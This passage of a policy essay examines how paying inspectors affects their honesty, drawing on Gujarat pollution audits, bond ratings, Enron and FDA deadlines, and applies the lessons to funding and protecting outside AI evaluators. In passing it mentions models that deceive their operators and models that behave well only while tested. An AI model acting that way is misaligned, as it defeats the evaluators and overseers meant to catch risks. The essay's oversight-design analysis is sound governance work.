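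Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to need an audit. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

- A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
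- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual levels in both groups.

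Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

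The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less solid than the one on honesty because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

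The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest AI evaluations might similarly change little unless a bad result has consequences for the developer.

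### Why the result isn't only about payment

The experiment had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so it can't show how much the central pool contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. An auditor paid a fixed fee could still accept a bribe if he didn't fear repeat measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

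The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have made auditors honest. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average. A typical auditor would therefore still have earned more by inventing the readings.

Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

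Gujarat adopted much of the package across the state in January 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the study, lists random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the changes, but not the accuracy bonus (3ie 2019). Plants still pay for their audits, according to J-PAL, but the cost is fixed and software picks the auditor. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, because it paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The reform shows that a company can pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector or negotiating the price.

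The experiment is good evidence for changing several incentives together in AI evaluation. It is much weaker evidence that refusing developers' money is enough to make an evaluator reliable, because the developer may still choose who gets access and perhaps nobody will repeat the tests.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two best-known agencies, used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, investors could compare a Moody's rating paid for by a bond's issuer with an S&P rating of the same bond paid for by investors.

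*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, safer bonds cannot explain why the difference disappeared.

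S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which made the conflict of interest greater. If AI evaluators respond in the same way, the bias would be greatest when a large client's model is close to a risk threshold, and an average over all evaluations could hide it.

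The study doesn't establish which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 and more accurate afterwards, although that wouldn't easily explain why ratings changed only for bonds with larger conflicts of interest. Issuers that paid also gained bargaining power, so this study can't fully separate the effect of paying the rater from the effect of choosing it either.

Default rates are a better check on the accuracy of ratings. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. An AI evaluator that works with one developer for years will learn more about that developer's models, but may also become easier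 to influence.

Rating agencies can also profit from generous ratings. *Do rating agencies benefit* examines a recalibration that raised the ratings of Moody's and Fitch clients and lowered their borrowing costs. Afterwards, both agencies earned larger fees and gained market share.

### Whether the customer is a better payer

Rating agencies could charge investors again, but investors also have reasons to want high ratings. Financial rules often require an institution to hold more capital against a bond with a low rating, so an investor may prefer a risky bond with a high interest rate and an inflated rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. The same could happen in AI if a hospital or bank needed a certificate before it could use a model, because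 it would be paying for an evaluation that it wanted the model to pass.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But an agency could grade every security too high without changing the order, and an investor who relied on the grades would take too much risk. Similarly, an evaluator could correctly rank five AI models by danger and still be wrong to call the safest one safe.

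An agency's owners can matter as well as its customers. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and the length of time it had been held. AI developers' stakes in evaluators are therefore worth watching, even when the developers pay those evaluators no fee.

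### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits for years. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues use its auditor as an example of an inspector more loyal to its client than to the public. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting.

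The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation. But the account was much more important to the partners who ran it. In early 2001, Andersen took one of its accounting specialists off Enron work after he objected to some of Enron's methods and the company complained. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

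AI evaluators also have reputations to lose, which probably keeps many of them honest. Andersen's collapse shows that the risk to reputation can fail as a deterrent when the people managing a client have different incentives from their employer. A single scandal can't show how often this happens, because auditors who resist a client's pressure rarely make the news.

Broader research on auditors' fees has produced mixed results. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for consulting showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Neither study randomly assigned fees, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in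 other ways.

Audit fees are even harder to interpret, because a larger fee can pay for more work and also make the auditor more dependent on the client. The same is true of AI evaluators' fees.

In response to scandals like Enron's, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created a non-profit body to decide who can audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. It also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US markets regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

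### Drug companies' fees and the regulator's deadlines

Medicines are a different test case because every application to sell a drug in the United States goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so companies can't choose their reviewer. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency substantial fees, and in return it has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was first 12 months and later ten, and for priority drugs it was six.

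The fees paid for more reviewers, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of whether drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline caused more harm than other drugs. They counted drugs that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons, or that later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They found these problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

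The FDA couldn't reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that, according to an FDA official, the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. The agency's own numbers also showed more withdrawals among those drugs, but Fierce Pharma noted that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and released a revised analysis that July, but said the FDA had missed many warnings too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, respectively, so a few errors could noticeably change the result.

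A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), confirmed that approvals cluster before deadlines. A pending priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

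Critics again challenged the link to safety, but not the pile-up. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in the data and missing variables that could explain the results. After making corrections, they found no robust or significant relationship. At least one of them, Nardinelli, was an economist at the FDA, the agency whose decisions were in question, which is a reason to check the corrections but not enough to dismiss them.

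Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, their comparison measures the effect of the deadline, not of the fees. All the drugs they compared were reviewed after the fee system began, whether they were approved early, just before the deadline or late. The studies therefore don't show that reviewers favoured the companies that paid the fees.

Regulators also seem to hurry without a formal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of approvals in their international sample came in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these busy periods had significantly more reported side effects, including deaths. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, partly because widely used drugs attract more of them. Faster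 approval can also save lives if regulators are normally too cautious, a benefit the study couldn't measure.

The drug studies are more relevant to the timing of AI evaluations than to their funding. They give some reason to worry about a test that ends just before a planned launch, even if the evaluator has no financial conflict of interest. They also suggest that a company can pay a fee for inspection without controlling who inspects it. But the FDA can refuse approval, while most outside AI evaluators can only write a critical report and hope that the developer delays its launch.

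### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These industries differ in who chooses the inspector and in how anyone finds out later whether the inspector was right.

| Inspection | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Later check on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plants, before the reform | The plant | The plant | Little oversight |
| Gujarat plants, in the experiment | A central pool | A lottery | Repeat measurements, usually within weeks |
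| Bond ratings | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | Defaults, over several years |
| US company audits | The company | The company's board | Corrected accounts, official inspections and lawsuits |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | Nobody; the FDA reviews every drug | Harm to patients |
| Outside AI evaluations | Developers, donors or governments | Usually the developer | Rarely any |

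There are few frontier developers, so an AI evaluator depends more on each client than a Gujarat auditor did, which could make the bias worse. A Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full schedule would lose about 7% of its business if one client left. An AI evaluator with three paying clients of equal size would lose a third.

A small market also limits what an experiment could detect. If paying AI evaluators differently reduced false reports as much as the Gujarat package did, from about 29% to 6%, researchers would need roughly 80 independent evaluations to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That might be possible, since the system cards in the ICML study contained about twice that many outside evaluations. But detecting an effect as small as the one in bond ratings would take far more. The evaluations would also involve so few developers that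 unusual behaviour by one could distort the result.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce, which makes a lottery harder to run. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it had room for, and any certified firm could measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators specialise, so an organisation that can judge a model's advice on growing a virus may be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its operators. For some risks, a lottery might have only two or three evaluators to draw from, and a developer could make a good guess about which one would be assigned.

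An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such learning is expensive, as in financial auditing, but Mählmann's results are a reason not to make them too long. A fixed term of a few years could limit both problems, though none of these studies tested how long it should be.

The lack of a settled measure of the truth is a harder problem. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and compare the numbers. A second evaluator could repeat an automated AI test, such as one that measures refusal rates, in almost the same way if the developer kept the tested version of the model. But no instrument can check a judgement that a model is unlikely to help someone start an epidemic. Investors can check credit ratings against later defaults, but waiting for a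 catastrophe to check a safety judgement would be unacceptable. It would also be uninformative if catastrophes were rare, because even a careless evaluator would usually appear to have been right.

Secretly planting faults in a model was suggested earlier as a way to measure how effective testing is. It would also give researchers a known answer to check evaluators against. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman that recommends a similar contract, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. Planted faults would allow an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat. But an evaluator that reliably finds them might still miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

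The Gujarat auditors also had legal backing, as plants that submitted no audit risked closure, although about 30% in both groups still submitted none. A plant could run its filters during a scheduled audit visit and switch them off afterwards, a weakness that AI evaluations share. The engineers visited unannounced, but an outside AI evaluator usually can't test an unreleased model without notice, because the developer controls the evaluator's access. With a lottery and a central pool, the evaluator would no longer depend on the developer for money, but unless the evaluator had a right of access, the developer could still withhold the evidence it needed.

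## Proposals to reserve a minimum share or period for testing

Some AI researchers want developers to reserve a share of their spending or computing power for safety, similar to how Gujarat fixed the price of an audit so that industrial plants couldn't bargain it down. Regulators could also require a minimum number of staff or days of testing, or require testing to continue until the evidence is strong enough.

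### The call for one third

The best-known figure dates from October 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use in an open paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 with the same request.

Evaluating risks is one of five research problems the paper lists. The others are making models honest and easier to oversee, making them robust in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory. A developer could therefore reach the one-third share without paying for any extra tests. The paper also doesn't define "ethical use", which could cover much other work.

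The stated reason for the one-third share is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Bengio and colleagues don't derive it from an estimate of what the work would cost, and a third is not very close to parity, since it leaves twice as much for everything else. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release for the *Science* version, co-author Gillian Hadfield calls a third the minimum because AI companies spend far less on safety than on making their systems more capable. The release also estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. These are reasons to spend more, but they support 10% or 50% about as well as a third.

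Several of the same researchers repeated the call at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, but the wording varied. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), in October 2023 they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" to AI safety of a third of their AI research and development. This version is narrower because it leaves out ethical use. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The Beijing statement of March 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the third to both developers and government funders.

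In Venice that September, the scientists proposed that states, philanthropists and companies pay into independent funds, which should "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development spending. The statement, which Gardels reproduced in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, sets no date and doesn't bind any single company. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarizes the 2025 Shanghai statement, listing mandatory safety evaluations, global red lines and safer ways of building AI, but no spending share.

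No company or government appears to have adopted the one-third share. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only computing it had already secured. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, less than a fifth of what a one-third rule for computing would require. The broader aim is still current. Singapore organised a meeting of scientists in May 2026 to encourage enough investment in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

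### What a third would buy

For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on research, a third is $1.67 billion. The table uses the earlier prices to estimate the cost of a deliberately extravagant year of evaluation.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten releases, each with the full package of tests and audits and enough automated runs to bound a failure rate at 1 in a million | $220 million |
| 500 evaluation staff at $464,000 each, including overheads | $232 million |
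| 100 jailbreak searches, each as large as the measured part of OpenAI's search on GPT-6 Astra | $40 million |
| Ten further laboratory trials with novices | $19 million |
| **Total** | **$511 million** |

All of this comes to about 10% of the developer's research spending and less than a third of the reserved money. The developer would also struggle to hire the 500 people, because evaluators are scarce.

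Other estimates are far lower. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that OpenAI might need $25 million to replicate a year of METR's and Apollo Research's work, or roughly a thousandth of the likely cost of training GPT-6. The $25 million would use 1.5% of the $1.67 billion.

Even after the extravagant year, the developer would have $1.16 billion left for research on problems such as oversight and interpretability, which can use enormous amounts of computing. That research may be worth the money, but it could use up the whole third. A rule meant to guarantee testing would therefore need a separate line for it, and in this example 10% would be ample.

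### A share of computing power, and the problem of relabelling

A developer can meet a required share by reclassifying work it already does. The hypothetical developer described earlier could report anything from 1% to 35% for the same year's spending. Bengio and colleagues' list makes this easy because it includes research on honesty and robustness, which also improves the product.

One detailed answer to relabelling comes from a proposal to slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, either in the company or at outside non-profits. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal came a week after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in July 2026, to help build the tools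 for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because most research is probably a mixture of both. It would instead make companies publish the code and results of the work they do with the reserved computing. A company that used this computing to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with access to the complete records would decide which details could stay secret.

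Publication has drawbacks too. Companies may keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a virus could be dangerous. Testing would therefore need more exceptions than most safety research, and companies could use those exceptions to hide other work.

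The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, which it considers acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum to about 25% once the arrangement produced useful safety research. Epoch AI's estimates imply that research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025. If that was still true in July 2026, the 6% of research computing that Anthropic used for safety was about 3.6% of its total computing. A 5% minimum would then require somewhat more safety computing than Anthropic already used, and a 25% minimum about seven times as much.

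Giving safety a larger share of computing early on may reduce risk more than giving it a constant share. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that gives safety 5% of its computing and faces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, the same as in Gan's race model. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8% lowers the chance to 57.7%. With the same loss of service to customers, the company could instead start at 25.8% and return to 5% about three tenths of the way through the model's scale of AI progress. This lowers the chance to 52.1%, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks.

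This argument applies better to inventing tests than to running them. A good test can be useful for years, but its result for one model may reveal little about the next. A company that followed Gan's schedule for its whole evaluation budget could run short of computing power just when its most dangerous models needed testing.

### Minimum periods and staffing ratios

The 20 business days in the EU Code are only an example, but a regulator could make a testing period binding. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, since the release date is public and an evaluator knows when its access began. It would be harder to show that the developer used the time well. The developer could begin the period with an unfinished version of the model, or give evaluators such a slow connection that they could run few tests.

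Restarting the minimum testing period after every change would stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another. But a developer that found a flaw late in that period would have a reason to leave it unfixed, or to describe the fix as minor. The rule would need a shorter retest for safety fixes. A minimum can also become a deadline in practice if the developer sets the launch date before testing starts and allows only the minimum time.

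The AI Futures Project proposes a different kind of waiting period, under which companies could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Evaluators would have time to study a model before it could help build its successors, though the rule wouldn't require anyone to test it. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, so the wait could reduce some of the risks from internal use that a pre-release testing period misses. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research. If the rule exempted testing and safety research, as the AI Futures Project would ideally like, relabelling would again be a problem.

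A staffing ratio might require one evaluator for every ten people who work on making models more capable. A company with 2,000 such people would need 200 evaluators. Companies could easily meet the ratio by hiring junior evaluators or giving existing staff new job titles. The Chinese government project that had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers would have met it easily. As AI does more of the research, headcount will also become a poorer measure of how much work needs checking.

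A strict ratio could also weaken outside checks as it strengthens internal testing. Five companies of that size would need 1,000 evaluators between them, and the obvious places to recruit them are the non-profits and government institutes that test the companies' models.

### Budgets that follow the measured risk

Under the Venice recommendations, a model would need only limited testing until its abilities reached an early-warning threshold. Above the threshold, the developer would need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.

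Others would apply the same principle to AI that automates AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automation. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes oversight requirements that increase as AI speeds up research.

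Under a risk-based rule, someone has to look for the risk before the budget can be set. A developer that searches carelessly may find little danger and so be required to do little further testing. In the budget formula used earlier, a developer that underestimates the initial risk by a factor of ten leaves the chance of disaster ten times as high as it should be, even if it would bear the whole loss. The rule therefore needs a minimum amount of initial testing, preferably by someone other than the developer.

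The AI Futures Project would have several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government would set a limit on that risk, for example 1% a month. This limit is very high, since if three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The project acknowledges that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours, but thinks even 1% a month might be extremely difficult to achieve.

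Under such a limit, companies could choose the combination of testing, safeguards and delay that reduced the risk at the lowest cost. They would have little reason to relabel spending, but a strong incentive to press the assessors for a lower estimate. A biased estimate would also be harder to expose than a false record of computing use, because estimating risk requires judgement.

### Testing until a stated confidence

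A rule could also require developers to keep testing until they can support a particular claim, however long that takes. The scientists in Beijing came close to proposing this when they said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, through evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross red lines. For an automated test, a regulator might ask for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

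The rule would have to specify what happens after a failure. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't meet the standard. It still has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the developer can extend the test to 47,000 runs with one failure allowed, then to 63,000 with two and 78,000 with three, the model's chance of passing at some point rises to about 11%. To keep that chance at 5%, the regulator would have to limit the extensions in advance and require more runs at each stage.

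Some tests can't reach the required confidence in a reasonable time. Under a strict confidence rule, the unclear result of the laboratory trial with novices would have blocked a release until someone ran a trial about six times as large. A regulator might accept that delay for a model that could help start an epidemic, but probably not for every new version.

### Small developers, and minimums that become ceilings

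The table compares how developers could use relabelling or other means to get around each rule, how much each rule would burden small developers, and what outsiders would need in order to check compliance.

| Rule | Easiest way around it | Effect on small developers | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of research spending | Count product work as safety | May not cover the fixed cost of testing | Accounts with an agreed definition |
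| Share of computing | Run capability research as safety research | Takes computing they may need to catch up | Logs or published results |
| Minimum period | Test an early version, or restrict access | Same delay as a large company | Dates and access records |
| Staffing ratio | Change job titles or hire juniors | One or two people must cover every risk | Staff records |
| Budget tied to risk | Search less thoroughly | Light if their models are weak | Inside access |
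| Stated confidence | Choose easy tests | Same number of runs as a large company | Full test records |

Many testing costs don't depend on a company's size, so reserving a percentage of spending can leave a small company with too little to cover them. A developer that spends $20 million on research would have to reserve $6.7 million, slightly less than the price of the $7.1 million package of tests and audits. The reserve of a developer that spends $5 billion would buy about 235 of these packages. Regulators could exempt small companies, as California does for many of SB 53's duties, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. An exemption based on the model's abilities would fit the risk better, although the company would have to pay for enough testing to show that its model qualified.

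A company could treat any of these minimums as a maximum, as it might a legal minimum number of days. It could then stop testing once it had met the quota, even if testers had just noticed something strange. A confidence rule handles this better because an unexpected failure automatically lengthens the test, but only if it is a kind of failure that somebody decided to count before testing began.

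## Proposals to pay outside evaluators without making them depend on the company

A minimum budget makes a developer pay for testing, but it doesn't protect a tester who reports something the developer dislikes. An appendix to the January 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues lists other ways to pay outside evaluators. Insurers could pay them, or a regulator could pay them from a pool of money it collects. Businesses in high-stakes sectors could pay for evidence about the models they use. The money could also come from an industry-wide levy managed by an industry body or an independent organisation.

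The appendix identifies insurers and regulators as the payers most likely to want an accurate answer, but it calls for more research instead of recommending a payment model. Agreement on a model might have been difficult because the paper's contributors include Dean Ball, who has proposed a system of private verifiers; someone from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such a system; and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance.

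An evaluator's independence under any of these arrangements depends on who collects the money, who picks the evaluator, who receives the report, and what happens if the finding is bad. If a hospital chain paid for an evaluation, for example, it would pick the evaluator and read the report, and the developer would lose a sale if the finding was bad. But the chain would mostly be paying to avoid its own losses, and would usually be testing a model already on the market.

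### A fund that the companies pay into

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most specific plan for a pooled fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this contribution to what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

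Five such companies would together contribute between $47.5 million and $250 million a year. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, the fund could employ between 100 and 540 people, in a field that now has a few hundred.

Under the plan, an independent non-profit fund would collect the money, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would need a record of good red teaming and strong security. After a set period, an evaluator would have to move to a different company. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The plan is much less specific about what follows a bad finding. It gives the fund no power to delay a release, so a bad finding would have consequences only through publicity or some other law.

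The levy on capital spending may also miss some of the companies it is meant for. When a developer rents its chips, as OpenAI does from Microsoft, the data centre's owner records the capital spending, so the levy could charge Microsoft and collect little from OpenAI. Charging a percentage of all computing costs, rented or owned, would fix this.

Companies could also stop contributing to the fund if they didn't like the results, but the fund could spread the loss across all its evaluators. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator with three equal paying clients loses a third when one leaves. A law that made the levy compulsory would remove this threat, but companies would still control access to unreleased models unless the law covered that too.

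Control of the fund could also change over time. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies set up, to provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cite that fund as a precedent because the independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. The Forum has since taken over its management. A new fund would need rules that prevent its contributors from doing the same.

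### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed the idea of "regulatory markets". The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters think legislators understand AI too poorly to write good technical rules, and that competing private bodies could keep the rules up to date.

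California has enacted part of such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each must report to the agency and the legislature every year. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

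California's two laws organise the supply of verifiers but do little to create demand, because audits are still voluntary. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for certification. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The digest of the final law doesn't mention this presumption, or the fees that earlier drafts would have let the state charge verifiers. Hadfield endorsed the bill when it was first introduced, in a statement from Sen. McNerney's office that praised its mix of private expertise and public oversight. Connecticut included a weaker reward in a pilot scheme enacted in spring 2026. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help a company in court without fully shielding it.

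The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes, which gives a verifier a financial reason to be lenient. A small market strengthens that incentive. If three verifiers divided five developers between them, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one would cost it more than half its income.

Supporters can reply that a verifier that goes easy on one client could lose its licence, and with it all of its clients. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the regulator to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make.

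That threat works only if someone discovers the mistake. In Gujarat, engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements within weeks, but a mistake about a rare kind of disaster could take years to discover. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, which would be closer to the body that oversees American company auditors. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have weakened another check on verifiers by making them immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

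### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would choose an evaluator, pay it and read its report. A bad finding would raise the premium or lead the insurer to refuse cover. If the law prohibited releases without insurance, a refusal from every insurer would block the release. The insurer would have a reason to reject a careless assessment, because accepting one could lose it money.

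How much an insurer would spend on testing depends on how much it could lose. In the earlier illustration, a model has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay out $200 million, so an evaluation that leads to fixes and halves the risk is worth $100 million to it. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected payout is only $20 million and the same evaluation is worth $10 million. If a law required only a small policy, insurers would spend much less on testing than the danger justifies.

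Insurers also care only about harm that a court would make the developer pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that under current American law, a developer is generally liable only if the victim can prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution against a new kind of disaster, so compulsory insurance would also need a stricter liability rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed regulatory framework, calls liability the hardest part to pin down.

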